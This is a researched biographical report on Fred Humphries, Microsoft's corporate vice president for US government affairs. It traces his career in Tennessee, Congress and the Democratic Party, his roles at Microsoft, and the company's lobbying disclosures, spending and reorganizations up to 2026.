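# Fred Humphries: from congressional staffer to head of Microsoft's US government affairs

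## Jobs in Tennessee, Congress, the Democratic Party and industry before 2000

Fred Humphries (Frederick S. Humphries Jr.) is Microsoft's corporate vice president for US government affairs. He leads the company's dealings with Congress, the White House, federal agencies, and state and local governments. Before joining Microsoft in 2000, he spent about a decade working in Tennessee state government, on Capitol Hill, at the Democratic Party's national headquarters, and in the policy offices of a doctors' association and a telephone company. *Fred Humphries*, a biography from Meridian, a Washington nonprofit on whose board he sits, describes him as Microsoft's "chief public policy advocate" on federal, state and civic affairs.

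Government affairs is the part of a company that deals with lawmakers and officials. The work involves a good deal of explaining, monitoring and paperwork, as well as lobbying, which means contacting lawmakers or officials to influence their decisions. US federal law requires companies and lobbyists to disclose lobbying above set thresholds. In Auburn University's *Fred Humphries, Corporate VP of US Government Affairs, Microsoft*, a careers video for students, Humphries calls himself an ambassador to the White House, Capitol Hill and the state capitals. His example of a day's work is checking on Microsoft's application for a license to do business with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Asking an agency about the status of an application becomes lobbying only if the company also presses the agency to approve it.

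Lobbyists often come from government, and federal disclosure filings record the official posts they used to hold. One lobbyist's entry in ProPublica's lobbying database, for instance, lists service as senior policy adviser and counsel to Speaker Nancy Pelosi from 2003 to 2009.

The fullest account of Humphries's earlier jobs is a list that National Journal, a Washington publication on politics and policy, printed with an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic. The list gives years but not months, and runs without a gap from 1990 to 2000. It is headed "Selected Work History," so it may leave out other jobs.

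### Education and early influences

Humphries comes from Nashville. He studied political science at Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college in Atlanta, from 1979 to 1983, and then law at Temple University in Philadelphia. He received his law degree in 1986, according to Temple's alumni profile, *Frederick Humphries, Esq*. National Journal's list of his jobs includes none practicing law and none from the first four years after law school.

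When an interviewer asked for the landmark moment of his career, Humphries declined to pick one and instead described the kinds of experience that had shaped him: campaigns, work for a governor and on Capitol Hill, and jobs at two companies and a trade association. He put campaigns first and said he had worked in four presidential ones. *Frederick S. Humphries, Jr*, a board member's biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, gives the same number. So does Eggerton's *Microsoft Taps New Chief Lobbyist*, a trade press report on a later promotion, which credits the information to Microsoft. All three accounts probably go back to Humphries or his employer, so their agreement is weak confirmation. None of them includes a candidate or a year. Some of the campaign work may date from the 1988 election, which fell between law school and his first state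 job, a period for which no jobs are listed.

He also named his father as a role model. The elder Humphries, a physical chemist, became a university president at 37 and later headed Florida A&M University, a historically Black university. According to Humphries, his father went to companies that complained they could not find Black scientists and engineers, and asked them to pay for scholarships. He then visited high schools and offered parents a full scholarship for their child, a summer internship at a firm such as Boeing or Honeywell, and a path to a doctorate. Humphries went along on some of these trips and traces his interest in computer science education to them.

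### Tennessee and a new congressman's office, 1990–1994

Humphries's first listed job was director of policy planning at Tennessee's Department of Mental Health, from 1990 to 1993. A planning director in a state agency works out which programs the department should run and what money or legislation they would need. The job would have shown him how an agency carries out the laws that legislators pass.

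In 1993 he became legislative liaison to Ned Ray McWherter, Tennessee's Democratic governor. A liaison takes the governor's bills to the legislature, finds out who will vote for them, and brings back the members' objections and requests. Of all his posts in government, this one comes closest to the work of a company's government affairs staff, because a liaison speaks for someone else to people who are free to refuse. It also gave him experience in a state capital, which was relevant to his first job at Microsoft, running state government affairs.

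He moved to Washington the same year as chief of staff to Representative Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat and fellow Morehouse graduate. Bishop had won his seat in 1992 (University of Virginia, *Sanford D. Bishop, Jr*). He recalled in a tribute that he had run against the sitting congressman, Charles Hatcher, in the Democratic primary (Office of Congressman Sanford D. Bishop, Jr., *Congressman Bishop Mourns the Passing of Former U.S. Rep. Charles Hatcher*, 2026). Bishop's congressional office opened in January 1993, and Humphries probably arrived some months later, since his two Tennessee jobs also ran into that year.

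A chief of staff runs a member's office, which includes managing hiring, the budget, the legislative staff and the district offices, and deciding who gets the member's time. Many House offices then called this job administrative assistant, or "AA." University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center's *Congressional Black Caucus 103rd Congress 1993*, a guide to the caucus that Bishop had just joined, lists the AA as the staff contact for its chairman, Kweisi Mfume, and for several other officers. The caucus had 40 members at the time, more than ever before.

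Bishop's office often dealt with agriculture. GovInfo's *Bishop, Sanford D., Jr. (a Representative from Georgia)*, an index from the federal government's publications site, shows that in 1994 he introduced technical corrections to the law on inspecting egg products and a resolution for a National Sarcoidosis Awareness Day. He cosponsored measures on the competitiveness of American farming, the rice industry and volunteer radio operators. This was ordinary work for a first-term member from a rural district and far from technology policy, but such an office handles requests in much the same way whatever the industry.

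### The party and the doctors, 1994–1997

Humphries left Bishop's office in 1994 to become southern political director of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organization. A regional political director links headquarters with a region's state parties, candidates and officeholders. The job is with the party rather than the government, but most of the director's contacts hold or seek office.

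The South was a difficult assignment. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, with large gains in the region. The Los Angeles Times' *Outlook Grim as Democrats Assess South* reported that in 1995 four southern House Democrats, two of them from Louisiana, quit the committee that runs the party's House campaigns, complaining that it did not tolerate differences of opinion. A southern political director had to maintain working relationships with politicians like these, for whom the national party had become a burden. The years alone don't show whether Humphries started before or after the 1994 election.

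In 1995 he joined the American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of physicians, as assistant director of congressional affairs. This was his first job representing a private interest to Congress. The AMA's members in every district were a great advantage in that work. In a letter to federal election officials, the American Medical Association (1994) reported that it had about 290,000 members in 1993.

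The association's staff prepared those members to make its case themselves. American Medical News, the AMA's own newspaper, reported on one physician, Dr. Edwards, who argued with a House member's policy analyst over how to interpret a patient protection bill's provision on health plans' liability. Edwards held his ground, and the analyst eventually agreed to look at the wording again. Edwards credited his own medical society and the AMA's legislative division, which interprets bills. The bill dates from after Humphries's time at the association, and the AMA's newspaper may be biased in its favor, but the episode gives a fair idea of how doctors presented the staff's interpretation of legislation to Congress.

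Another former AMA lobbyist put more weight on knowing people. In *Advocate Summary*, an interview summary from a University of North Carolina research site, the lobbyist recalls managing an AMA committee on Medicare's fees for physicians. The federal agency that ran Medicare sent an observer to every meeting. Later the lobbyist moved to the AMA's Washington office, and at about the same time the observer became the agency's director of coverage. They already knew each other, and the agency listened to the AMA. If that is how lobbying works, a career like Humphries's, with new colleagues every year or two, builds contacts that an employer will pay for. This is an inference from the lobbyist's story, and Humphries has not described his own work at the AMA that way.

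### Back to Capitol Hill, 1997–1999

Humphries returned to Congress in 1997 as senior policy adviser to Richard Gephardt of Missouri, the leader of the House Democrats. Gephardt had been majority leader until the Republicans took over in 1995 and then served as minority leader until 2003, according to the Gephardt Institute's *The Honorable Richard A. Gephardt*. A policy adviser to a party leader helps settle the party's position on an issue by dealing with its members on the relevant committees, other members who have a stake, and interest groups on every side. Humphries had seen the House from one member's office when he worked for Bishop, and the job with Gephardt gave him a view of the whole Democratic caucus, which then lacked the votes to pass anything on its own.

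None of his biographies lists the subjects he handled. Health is a natural guess, since he had spent two years at the AMA. Another Gephardt aide, a Mr. Crosby, was an AMA vice president from 1990 to 1996, and his divisions included health policy, according to the Missouri Historical Society's *Staffer Bios*.

Humphries worked on Capitol Hill twice, for roughly one year with Bishop and two with Gephardt, and spent about three years in between at the DNC and the AMA.

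Official records provide little evidence for or against these dates. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 106th Congress* (1999) lists 14 people on Gephardt's leadership staff in June 1999, but not Humphries. That fits a departure earlier in the year. However, nobody on the list has the title of policy adviser, so the directory may have left such staff out. It also lists Sharon Daniels, although the Missouri Historical Society dates her work for Gephardt to about 1989 to 1998. An error of up to a year in either direction seems normal for sources of this type.

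### US West, Qwest and the year 2000

Sources differ on the name of Humphries's next employer. National Journal lists him as vice president and executive director of public policy at Qwest from 1999 to 2000, and Aspen Ideas Festival's speaker biography, *Fred Humphries*, also names Qwest. ITIF lists him as executive director of public policy at "U.S. West Communications."

The two versions almost certainly describe one job. US West was the regional telephone company for much of the western United States. Qwest, a newer long-distance carrier, merged with it in mid-2000, and the combined company kept the Qwest name. CU Times' *Colorado-Wyoming League Hires Away Chief Lobbyist From Telecom Firm Qwest* (2004) shows the same succession in the career of another lobbyist, who worked for Mountain Bell, US West and Qwest. In February 2000 the company was still called US West, so Humphries probably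 spent most of his time there under that name.

The February date comes from a press release in which Microsoft (2000) announced that it had hired Edward Tobin, US West's vice president for public policy. The release also describes the operation in which Humphries worked. Tobin coordinated US West's legislative, political and regulatory activity through offices in Washington and 14 western and midwestern states, and he directed its political action committee, which gives money to candidates. US West had hired him in 1997 to rebuild its government affairs programs as competition in the telephone business increased. Telephone companies answer to state as well as federal regulators, so the work again involved many capitals.

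Tobin took charge of federal, state and local government relations at Microsoft, and Humphries joined the company the same year. Tobin may have recruited his colleague, but the release does not mention Humphries, and no biography of Humphries mentions Tobin.

National Journal lists one more job between Qwest and Microsoft, as political director of the DNC in 2000. This is a bigger job than the southern one, especially in a presidential year. Los Angeles Times' *Political Briefing* recounted after Paul Tully's death that he, as political director in 1992, was the national party's chief liaison to Bill Clinton's campaign headquarters in Little Rock. The nominee in 2000 was Al Gore, a former senator from Humphries's home state. There is no record of how long Humphries stayed or whether he was still there on election day, but he had three employers that year, so he cannot have been there for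 very long.

### Where the biographies differ

Most of the shorter biographies include only some of these posts.

| Years in National Journal | Post | Others that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | Director of policy planning, Tennessee Department of Mental Health | None |
| 1993 | Legislative liaison to Governor McWherter | ITIF (as "staff") |
| 1993–1994 | Chief of staff to Representative Bishop | ITIF |
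| 1994–1995 | Southern political director, DNC | ITIF |
| 1995–1997 | Assistant director of congressional affairs, AMA | Aspen Ideas Festival |
| 1997–1999 | Senior policy adviser to Gephardt | ITIF, Aspen Ideas Festival, Eggerton |
| 1999–2000 | Vice president and executive director of public policy, Qwest | Aspen Ideas Festival; ITIF (as US West) |
| 2000 | Political director, DNC | Possibly Eggerton |

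The last entry is uncertain because Eggerton calls Humphries "a political director" for the DNC, which could mean either of his jobs there. The other differences are only omissions, which are to be expected in a paragraph written for a conference program or a board page.

Temple credits Humphries with more than ten years in government, but the government posts on National Journal's list add up to about six years. Temple's figure is right only if it includes party jobs and campaigns, or work before 1990. ITIF's "almost 20 years" of state, federal, campaign and association experience must either start even earlier or include some of his time at Microsoft.

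More recent biographies leave out Humphries's jobs before 2000. Meridian's account of his career starts at Microsoft that year. Policing Project's *Fred Humphries*, from an advisory board on which he serves, includes only his two degrees from the earlier period.

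## From state government affairs director to corporate vice president

According to his official biographies, Humphries joined Microsoft in 2000 as director of state government affairs, became managing director of US government affairs in 2009, and became a corporate vice president in 2015. Meridian and Temple University describe these steps in nearly the same words, so both texts probably come from the company. Documents from the period support most of this account and include a promotion that the biographies omit.

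### The state team

Microsoft was expanding its government affairs staff when Humphries arrived. When it announced Edward Tobin's appointment, the company said encryption, privacy and intellectual property were coming up more often at the federal and state levels. Tobin replaced Kimberly Ellwanger, who had left in late 1999. Humphries probably reported to Tobin at first, though no source describes the reporting line.

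Humphries built a team that dealt with governors, mayors and local elected officials and reached every state capital. According to Meridian, he also made this work part of Microsoft's overall strategy, in coordination with the lobbying, policy and "public sector" teams, the last of which presumably sells to governments. This coordination is useful because a governor's administration may be buying Microsoft's software while the governor decides whether to sign a bill that affects the company.

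No source gives the size of the team. A lobbying registration, State of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Corporation*, lists the company's contact for Wisconsin as a "Central Region Manager" in Overland Park, Kansas, so Microsoft apparently covered at least some states from regional offices. The registration also lists Steve Ballmer as chief executive, a post he held from 2000 to 2014, so it may date from after Humphries's years as head of the state team.

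Posts on Microsoft's policy blog in 2013 give an idea of the subjects that state government affairs work covered. A director of state government affairs wrote about a town hall on technology with Virginia's candidates for governor, and a government affairs manager wrote about a visit by eight candidates for mayor of Seattle. In another post, Brad Smith, then the company's general counsel, asked which state would be next to count computer science as a math or science credit in high school.

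### Nineteen state attorneys general

In 2000 many states were also Microsoft's opponents in court. Nineteen state attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, had joined the US Justice Department's antitrust suit against the company. David Bender, a lawyer quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts (2000), traced their involvement to an earlier federal case over Microsoft's licensing practices, in which the states had taken no part. That case ended in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, which many attorneys general considered too lenient. This time, Bender said, they wanted much stiffer remedies than the federal government did.

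Microsoft therefore had reason to win over the states as well as the Justice Department. TIME's *The Company Courts the A.G.s* reported that Microsoft hired close friends of several attorneys general and sent a key official to speak to a small town's chamber of commerce. In Iowa, the company hired two of Attorney General Tom Miller's best friends, both former legislators. State officials also told the magazine that Microsoft was helping to fund a new group for Republican attorneys general.

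In November 2001, nine states accepted a settlement after Microsoft made some final revisions at the states' request (Microsoft, 2001). Nine other attorneys general continued the case, as Taylor reported in *Gates And The States* (2001). *Microsoft Case Holdouts Are in Cross Hairs* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) described a lobbying battle between Microsoft and its opponents over these attorneys general. In California, a legislator allied with Microsoft who helped oversee the state budget wrote to Attorney General Bill Lockyer to question further spending on the lawsuit during a budget shortfall. In Connecticut, a professor who had consulted for Microsoft wrote a newspaper article accusing Attorney General Richard Blumenthal of "sabotaging" the settlement.

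None of these reports mentions Humphries. There is no evidence that he took part in this lobbying or that Microsoft hired him because of the case, and his biographies do not list attorneys general among the officials his team dealt with. But the California letter shows how hard it would have been to separate the lawsuit from ordinary state business, because the legislators whom a company's state staff meet about taxes or privacy also vote on the attorney general's budget.

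Carlson (2003) reported in *Microsoft Settles with Five More States and D.C.* that by October 2003 Microsoft had agreed to pay $1.55 billion in antitrust litigation. Carlson also reported Smith's view that the experience had taught the company to build better relationships with competitors and with government. A state government affairs team is an obvious way to build those relationships with government.

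### Redmond, not Washington, DC

When Microsoft chose Humphries for the federal job in December 2008, Eggerton reported that he was working at headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and would move to Washington, DC, in January. National Journal mistakenly wrote that he had been based at Microsoft's DC office since 2000.

Humphries confirmed the move in a post on Microsoft's blog, writing that he had recently come "back to D.C." from Washington state, where he had led the state government relations team. He added that Ballmer had addressed the House Democratic Caucus earlier that day. The transcript of the speech, *Steve Ballmer’s Comments at Democratic Caucus Retreat* (Ballmer, 2009), is dated February 6, 2009.

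It is less clear when he first went to Redmond. He could have spent time in the DC office after joining in 2000, but the only earlier period in the capital he mentions in the post is his work for Richard Gephardt. Working at headquarters would have made it easier to fit the state team's work into the company's strategy, since the executives who set it were there too.

### Succeeding Jack Krumholtz

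Humphries replaced Jack Krumholtz, who had opened Microsoft's federal government affairs office in March 1995 and expanded it to nearly twenty professionals. These details come from a biography by Krumholtz's next employer, the Glover Park Group, reproduced in LittleSis' *Jack Krumholtz*. Krumholtz was also an associate general counsel at Microsoft, according to the company's interview with him about its priorities in Congress (Microsoft, 2005).

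Krumholtz's office had just finished a large lobbying campaign against Yahoo's plan to hand over some of its paid search advertising to Google. Microsoft, which had been fighting an antitrust suit eight years earlier, competed with both companies and was now raising competition concerns about a rival. Google and Yahoo called off the deal. *Microsoft Loses Veteran Top Lobbyist* (Davis, 2008) described the campaign as successful, while Eggerton reported only the lobbying and the outcome.

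Humphries was not one of the company's registered lobbyists in that campaign's final months. Microsoft's filing for late 2008, U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2009), lists competition in online advertising among the issues lobbied on, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies lobbied. It lists Krumholtz as a lobbyist in all ten of its issue areas and Humphries in none. The filing for late 2009, U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2010), no longer lists Krumholtz, and Humphries appears in all ten areas. He had taken over an experienced team and kept most of it. Twelve of the 14 lobbyists in the earlier filing are still listed, along with four new ones, including Humphries.

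### "Federal" or "US" government affairs

Sources disagree about the name of the new job. Eggerton called it managing director of federal government affairs. In April, Kendrick (2009), a correspondent for a news service of Black newspapers, used the same title. Krumholtz, Humphries's predecessor, had signed a filing with that title in April 2008 (U.S. Senate (2008)). But Humphries signed his February 2009 post as managing director of "U.S. Government Affairs," and the later biographies use that title too. His own signature is better evidence than the press reports, whose writers may have carried over Krumholtz's title.

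"US" also describes the job better. Krumholtz ran the federal program, whereas Humphries, according to ITIF, manages both the federal and state teams. ITIF does not say when he took charge of both, but he probably kept responsibility for the states from the start, because he came from the state team and had the broader title within weeks of the move.

Sources disagree on his rank before 2009. The Aspen Ideas Festival says he joined in 2000 as managing director of state government affairs, while Meridian and Temple say he joined as director. Davis described him in December 2008, before he had started the new job, as "currently a managing director." The most likely explanation is that he joined as director and became managing director while still running the state team. If so, the 2009 promotion gave him a much larger job at the same nominal rank.

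Ed Ingle held the same rank. He signed Microsoft's January 2009 filing as managing director of federal government affairs, but by the January 2010 filing his title had also dropped the word "federal".

The Aspen Ideas Festival also dates Humphries's current role to 2009, although he did not become a corporate vice president until 2015. Both dates can be correct if "role" means leading US government affairs, which he has done under several titles.

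### Priorities in 2009

Humphries started in Washington just as Barack Obama became president, during a severe recession. In his February post, he summarized Ballmer's case for public investment. Ballmer wanted the government to recommit to funding basic research, strengthen math and science education, and use information technology to make health care, energy and broadband cheaper and more widely available.

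Humphries discussed the same themes in April at a briefing for media serving minority communities. Kendrick, who reported on the briefing, described Humphries's job as persuading the White House to pay attention to fields in which Microsoft had invested heavily: health care, education, energy and the environment, workforce development, and broadband. Humphries praised Obama's grasp of technology, saying he "gets it right like no one has done in a long, long time."

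His most detailed example was health records. He explained that patients could set up an online account, gather their medical records in it, decide which doctors and relatives could see them, and give doctors access in an emergency. The description fits HealthVault, a Microsoft product listed in the company's lobbying filings for 2008 and 2009. The 2009 filing also covers health reform bills, federal rules for implementing that year's economic stimulus law, and rules on notifying people of data breaches. Any of these could affect the market for such a product or the privacy duties of the company running it.

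On education, Humphries pointed to the School of the Future in Philadelphia, which had electronic whiteboards and a help desk for students with computer problems. He said attendance had reached 98 percent and that children wanted to go there. Kendrick did not compare that figure with attendance at other schools or in earlier years, so it cannot show that the technology was responsible. The briefing also covered DigiGirlz, a program in which mentors talk to girls about careers in technology.

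Kendrick's report has no details of what Humphries wanted on broadband. The filing for late 2009 lists broadband next to spectrum policy and "white spaces," the unused frequencies between television channels, which Microsoft wanted to open up for wireless internet. Energy was a newer subject. The late 2009 filing has a section on energy efficiency, climate change and a national smart grid, which the late 2008 filing lacks.

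### Vice president, then corporate vice president

The biographies go straight from managing director in 2009 to corporate vice president in 2015, but Humphries was already a vice president by November 30, 2011. In *Statement by Fred Humphries, Vice President, U.S. Government Affairs, Microsoft Corporation*, Humphries (2011) welcomed a bill to make it easier for companies and the government to share information about cyberattacks. He used the same title on Microsoft's blog in 2013, in posts about keeping advertising off piracy sites and about classroom lessons on mental health over Skype.

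Humphries was still a vice president on April 28, 2015, when he supported the USA Freedom Act, a bill to limit government surveillance, in a statement with the same heading (Humphries, 2015). He also urged Congress to clarify the law on access to data stored abroad and to update the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which he said predated the internet. If the biographies have the year right, his promotion must have come later in 2015.

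Microsoft's website labels Humphries "Corporate Vice President" on a blog post from July 17, 2015, but the label is no evidence of his rank at the time, because the site evidently updates such labels when people change jobs. It also labels Brad Smith "Vice Chair & President" on posts from 2016, although he did not become vice chair until 2021.

No source explains what changed with the new title. Corporate vice president is a senior executive rank at Microsoft, and the name of his area, US government affairs, stayed the same. This suggests that he rose in rank rather than took a new job, although his duties may also have grown.

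In September 2015, chief executive Satya Nadella made Smith president of Microsoft, a position vacant since 2002. Fortune (2015) reported that Smith also became chief legal officer and led staff in 55 countries, whose work included government affairs and public policy. Humphries's promotion may have been part of the same reorganization, but the only evidence is that both happened in 2015.

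## What the office does and how it fits under Brad Smith

Humphries leads US Government Affairs (USGA), a team within Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs (CELA), the Microsoft department that also includes the company's lawyers and regulatory staff. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, oversees CELA. He leads roughly 2,000 people in 54 countries, according to *Commissioner — Brad Smith*, a biography from AI for Good, a program of the UN's telecommunications agency. No source gives how many people work for Humphries.

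Meridian has the fullest description of his job. His team provides expertise on policy and regulation, handles "political engagement" and does outreach at the federal, state and local levels. He also oversees the Microsoft team that deals with the United Nations and other international organizations, and chairs the Global Government Affairs Council, which reviews the company's government affairs strategies and initiatives worldwide. No source lists the council's members or explains whether it can stop a plan or only comment on it. It probably helps keep Microsoft consistent, since governments soon learn what the company has promised to others.

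### Federal lobbying

Microsoft's quarterly disclosures are the best evidence of the federal work. Its filing with the U.S. Senate for April to June 2026 covers 13 issue areas. Much of it is typical for a software company, such as copyright, cybersecurity and government purchasing of technology, but it also lists undersea cables, carbon removal, skilled immigration and federal money for a high-speed rail line in the Pacific Northwest. The defense section includes the Pentagon's purchase of mixed-reality headsets, so the team works on sales to the government as well as laws. In the broadest area, computing, Microsoft reports lobbying both houses of Congress and 25 federal departments, agencies and offices, including the Postal Service.

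The filing lists 14 lobbyists, the same number as in late 2008, just before Humphries took over. Nine of them, including Humphries, appear in all 13 areas. A few others look like specialists. Tom Roesser appears only under taxes, and Paula Boyd only under computing and telecommunications. Those nine are unlikely to have all worked seriously on everything from patents to railways, so Humphries's name under a heading is weak evidence that he spent much time on that subject.

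The lists of topics need similar caution because Microsoft evidently carries some entries over from one quarter to the next. Much of the text repeats Microsoft's U.S. Senate filing for the same quarter of 2025, and both filings include the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data transfer agreement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020.

### What Microsoft spends

Microsoft spent $10.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, 2% less than in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Meta spent $26.29 million that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.62 million. Microsoft spent $2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), and about $3 million in the second, according to its *Lobbying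 Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

Other counts are lower. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a Bloomberg figure of $9.36 million for 2025. Citing a Microsoft filing, the data company Quiver Quantitative (2026) reported $2.39 million for the first quarter of 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, puts the first half of 2026 at around $5 million, about the same as in previous years.

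| Period | Issue One's count | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.1 million | $9.36 million |
| January–March 2026 | $2.6 million | $2.39 million |
| January–June 2026 | About $5.6 million | About $5 million |

Legis1, a site that compiles lobbying data, says totals differ because companies amend their filings and publishers treat subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms differently. In the first two rows, the gap for Microsoft is about $200,000 a quarter, while the two counts for Meta in 2025 are identical. A Microsoft subsidiary that files separately would explain Microsoft's gap, but that is a guess.

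The full 2026 total is not yet available because fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 2027. At its first-half pace, Microsoft would spend about $11 million on lobbying for the year, by Issue One's count. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, so Microsoft spent less.

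The filings give one total for all the issues a company lobbies on, so nobody can tell from them how much Microsoft spends on AI or taxes. They list bills and agencies, but not whether the company supports the bills or which officials its lobbyists met. They also exclude lobbying of state governments and donations to politicians, both of which are the kind of work Humphries's team does.

### State lobbying and political money

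States have their own disclosure rules. Microsoft reported to the State of Wisconsin that it spent $46,800 on lobbying there in the first half of 2025. That paid for 17 hours of communicating with officials and almost 114 hours of other work, presumably mostly research and preparation. A quarter of the effort went into one consumer data protection bill.

Microsoft and its executives have given $2.3 million to 301 recipients in the 2026 election cycle, according to Citation Needed, a website that tracks political money. The company and Smith gave a combined $80,000 to each of the Republican and Democratic committees for Senate campaigns.

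Microsoft put a much larger sum into state politics. Todd Bishop (2026) reported in *Washington governor rips Microsoft over TV ad in leaked audio* that the company had given more than $5 million to Washington Needs to Compete, a political action committee that had raised $13.8 million in all. The committee ran a television ad during Seahawks football games that said "Olympia is broken," referring to the state capital, and Governor Bob Ferguson criticized Microsoft for funding it. Microsoft's donations to the committee roughly equal six months of its federal lobbying spending. State affairs are part of Humphries's job, but there is no evidence of who at Microsoft approved the money.

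### Three tasks from one week

In his careers video for Auburn University, Humphries described a busy week. He gave the date as October 10 but didn't mention the year. It was probably 2019, because the US government restricted exports to Huawei that May, and the California privacy initiative he expected on the ballot went to voters in November 2020.

The task that day was the Huawei license, and Microsoft believed it met the guidelines. Executive branch officials would decide the matter without a vote in Congress. Because the decision concerned one company's request, the useful skills were knowing the procedure and whom to call.

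He said the next day's work could be on cybersecurity norms, the shared standards for how countries behave in cyberspace. Microsoft can't adopt these standards for governments, so it tries to persuade governments to agree on them. A team for the United Nations does this kind of work too, and Microsoft's federal filing still included the subject in 2026.

His other example was the California privacy initiative. Voters decide on an initiative directly, so good relations with legislators help less than usual. A company can ask the sponsors to change the text before it reaches the ballot, or it can pay for a campaign. Humphries did not say which of these Microsoft was considering, or whether it supported the measure.

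A federal lobbying report would show little of this. If Microsoft pressed officials to approve the Huawei license, the report might contain only a phrase such as "U.S.-China Trade Relations," which appears in the 2026 filing. It would not include the California work or Humphries's travel. In the previous couple of weeks he had been in San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington, DC.

### The 2021 reorganization

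In a memo to CELA dated June 29, Smith (2021) announced the department's biggest reorganization in 20 years. He expected many countries to introduce new regulation at once, in areas including privacy, cybersecurity, AI, digital safety and trade. He wrote that Microsoft would be "more focused on adapting to regulation than fighting against it."

Smith's example was Windows 11. On the day a House committee was passing antitrust bills for the technology industry, Microsoft announced that the new Windows would carry a second app store, from Amazon, and let developers use their own payment systems and keep all their revenue. Smith called the timing a coincidence but said the direction was deliberate. Legis1 describes Microsoft as opposing restrictions in the Open App Markets Act, but the lobbying filings give only the bill's name, not the company's position, and Smith's account of Windows 11 suggests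 that it did not oppose them.

Three government affairs teams continued to report directly to Smith. Humphries led the team for the United States, Casper Klynge the one for Europe, and John Frank the one for the UN and international organizations. Smith's wording implies that Microsoft had other government affairs teams. They probably belonged to the offices in 54 countries that he placed under Lisa Tanzi, a newly promoted general counsel.

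Smith put responsible AI, Microsoft's name for the internal rules and teams that govern how it builds and uses AI, in a different branch of the department. He moved it from the Technology and Corporate Responsibility group to the privacy and regulatory affairs team under Julie Brill, the chief privacy officer. Digital safety and accessibility compliance moved there too. He wanted the company to expand its regulatory staff before new laws passed, so that it could comply fully from the day they took effect.

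The people who wrote Microsoft's AI rules and the people who lobbied on AI law thus had no common boss below Smith. If legislators proposed a requirement that Microsoft's products did not yet meet, Brill's team would know how hard it was to comply, and Humphries's team would know whether the bill was likely to pass. If the two teams disagreed about what to tell Congress, only Smith had authority over both. They could work together without involving him, and he did ask CELA's teams to coordinate across the company, but the memo does not describe how these two teams did so.

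### Changes by late 2026

Humphries now oversees the UN team, which used to be separate. He had taken it over by January 2026, when *SEC536*, a page from the cybersecurity training company SANS, carried the same profile of him as Meridian did.

Humphries may no longer report to Smith. In 2025 Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, who had been deputy attorney general under President Biden, as president of global affairs. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco*, she leads the company's global policy work and its engagement with governments and international organizations worldwide. Read literally, that includes everything Humphries does, but no source confirms whether he now reports to her or still reports to Smith.

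Monaco would have trouble taking over his work in Washington, though. In March 2025, President Trump ordered that she lose her security clearance and her access to federal property, The Stack reported. In September he demanded that Microsoft fire her and called her "a menace to U.S. national security," according to *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired* (Dave Smith, 2025). The Stack also reported that she had focused heavily on Europe in her first months. Since she can hardly lead Microsoft's meetings in federal buildings, Humphries probably kept most of the contact with the administration, regardless of the organization chart.

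Brill has left the job she held in 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025) reported that she was retiring and that Cari Benn would succeed her as chief privacy officer. Jonathan Palmer had become chief legal officer, and Smith still oversaw CELA. It is unclear who took over responsible AI. *Tech Moves* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that Microsoft promoted Jenny Lay-Flurrie to corporate vice president of Trusted Technology in September 2026. Her new role could well cover responsible AI, but its name is the only evidence.

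### Who speaks in public

According to his official biography, Smith represents Microsoft publicly on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, immigration and several other issues. Humphries's biography describes his role as communicating with policymakers. Smith usually responds for the company in major disputes. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of visa fraud, and the company lost the ability to sponsor foreign workers for permanent residency. Smith replied in a Politico interview that someone had "failed to inform the vice president accurately about our numbers" (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith pushes back*). Humphries's team lobbies on skilled immigration, so his staff may well have been talking to the administration in private.

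Humphries has written publicly about less contentious subjects. His author page on Microsoft's blog lists eight posts, but not the ones from 2009 and 2013.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| July 17, 2015 | The Every Child Achieves Act and science and technology teaching in schools |
| December 9, 2015 | The Every Student Succeeds Act, on the same theme |
| April 29, 2016 | Microsoft's support for the Republican and Democratic conventions |
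| September 23, 2016 | The opening of the National Museum of African American History and Culture |
| July 27, 2017 | A Senate step toward reforming the law on email privacy |
| October 10, 2019 | The reopening of the National Children's Museum |
| June 9, 2021 | The annual report of Microsoft's Racial Equity Initiative |
| June 15, 2021 | The case for a technology alliance between the United States and Europe |

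Only three or four of these concern legislation or international policy. The rest are about the company's place in civic life, which is also part of a government affairs office's work. The children's museum post appeared on October 10, 2019, probably the day he described his week for Auburn. He has added nothing to the page since June 2021.

He was still in the job in July 2026. Meridian's profile from that month gives his current title, and Microsoft's Senate filing, signed on July 20, lists him as a lobbyist for the preceding quarter. No report of his departure or a successor has appeared since, so he very probably still holds the post in December 2026.

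## How AI policy became part of the job

Humphries's education and earlier jobs were all in law and politics, which would not explain a role in AI. AI policy probably became part of his job because legislators and officials took it up, and his office deals with them.

### AI's place among his issues

Temple University's profile of Humphries dates from about 2019, since it credits him with nearly 20 years at Microsoft. It lists his issues as cloud computing, taxes, privacy, trade, cybersecurity, education, immigration and "emerging technologies," which presumably included AI. Microsoft had already adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018, as Smith told the Senate in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023). But AI evidently did not yet matter enough in Washington and the state capitals to be listed separately.

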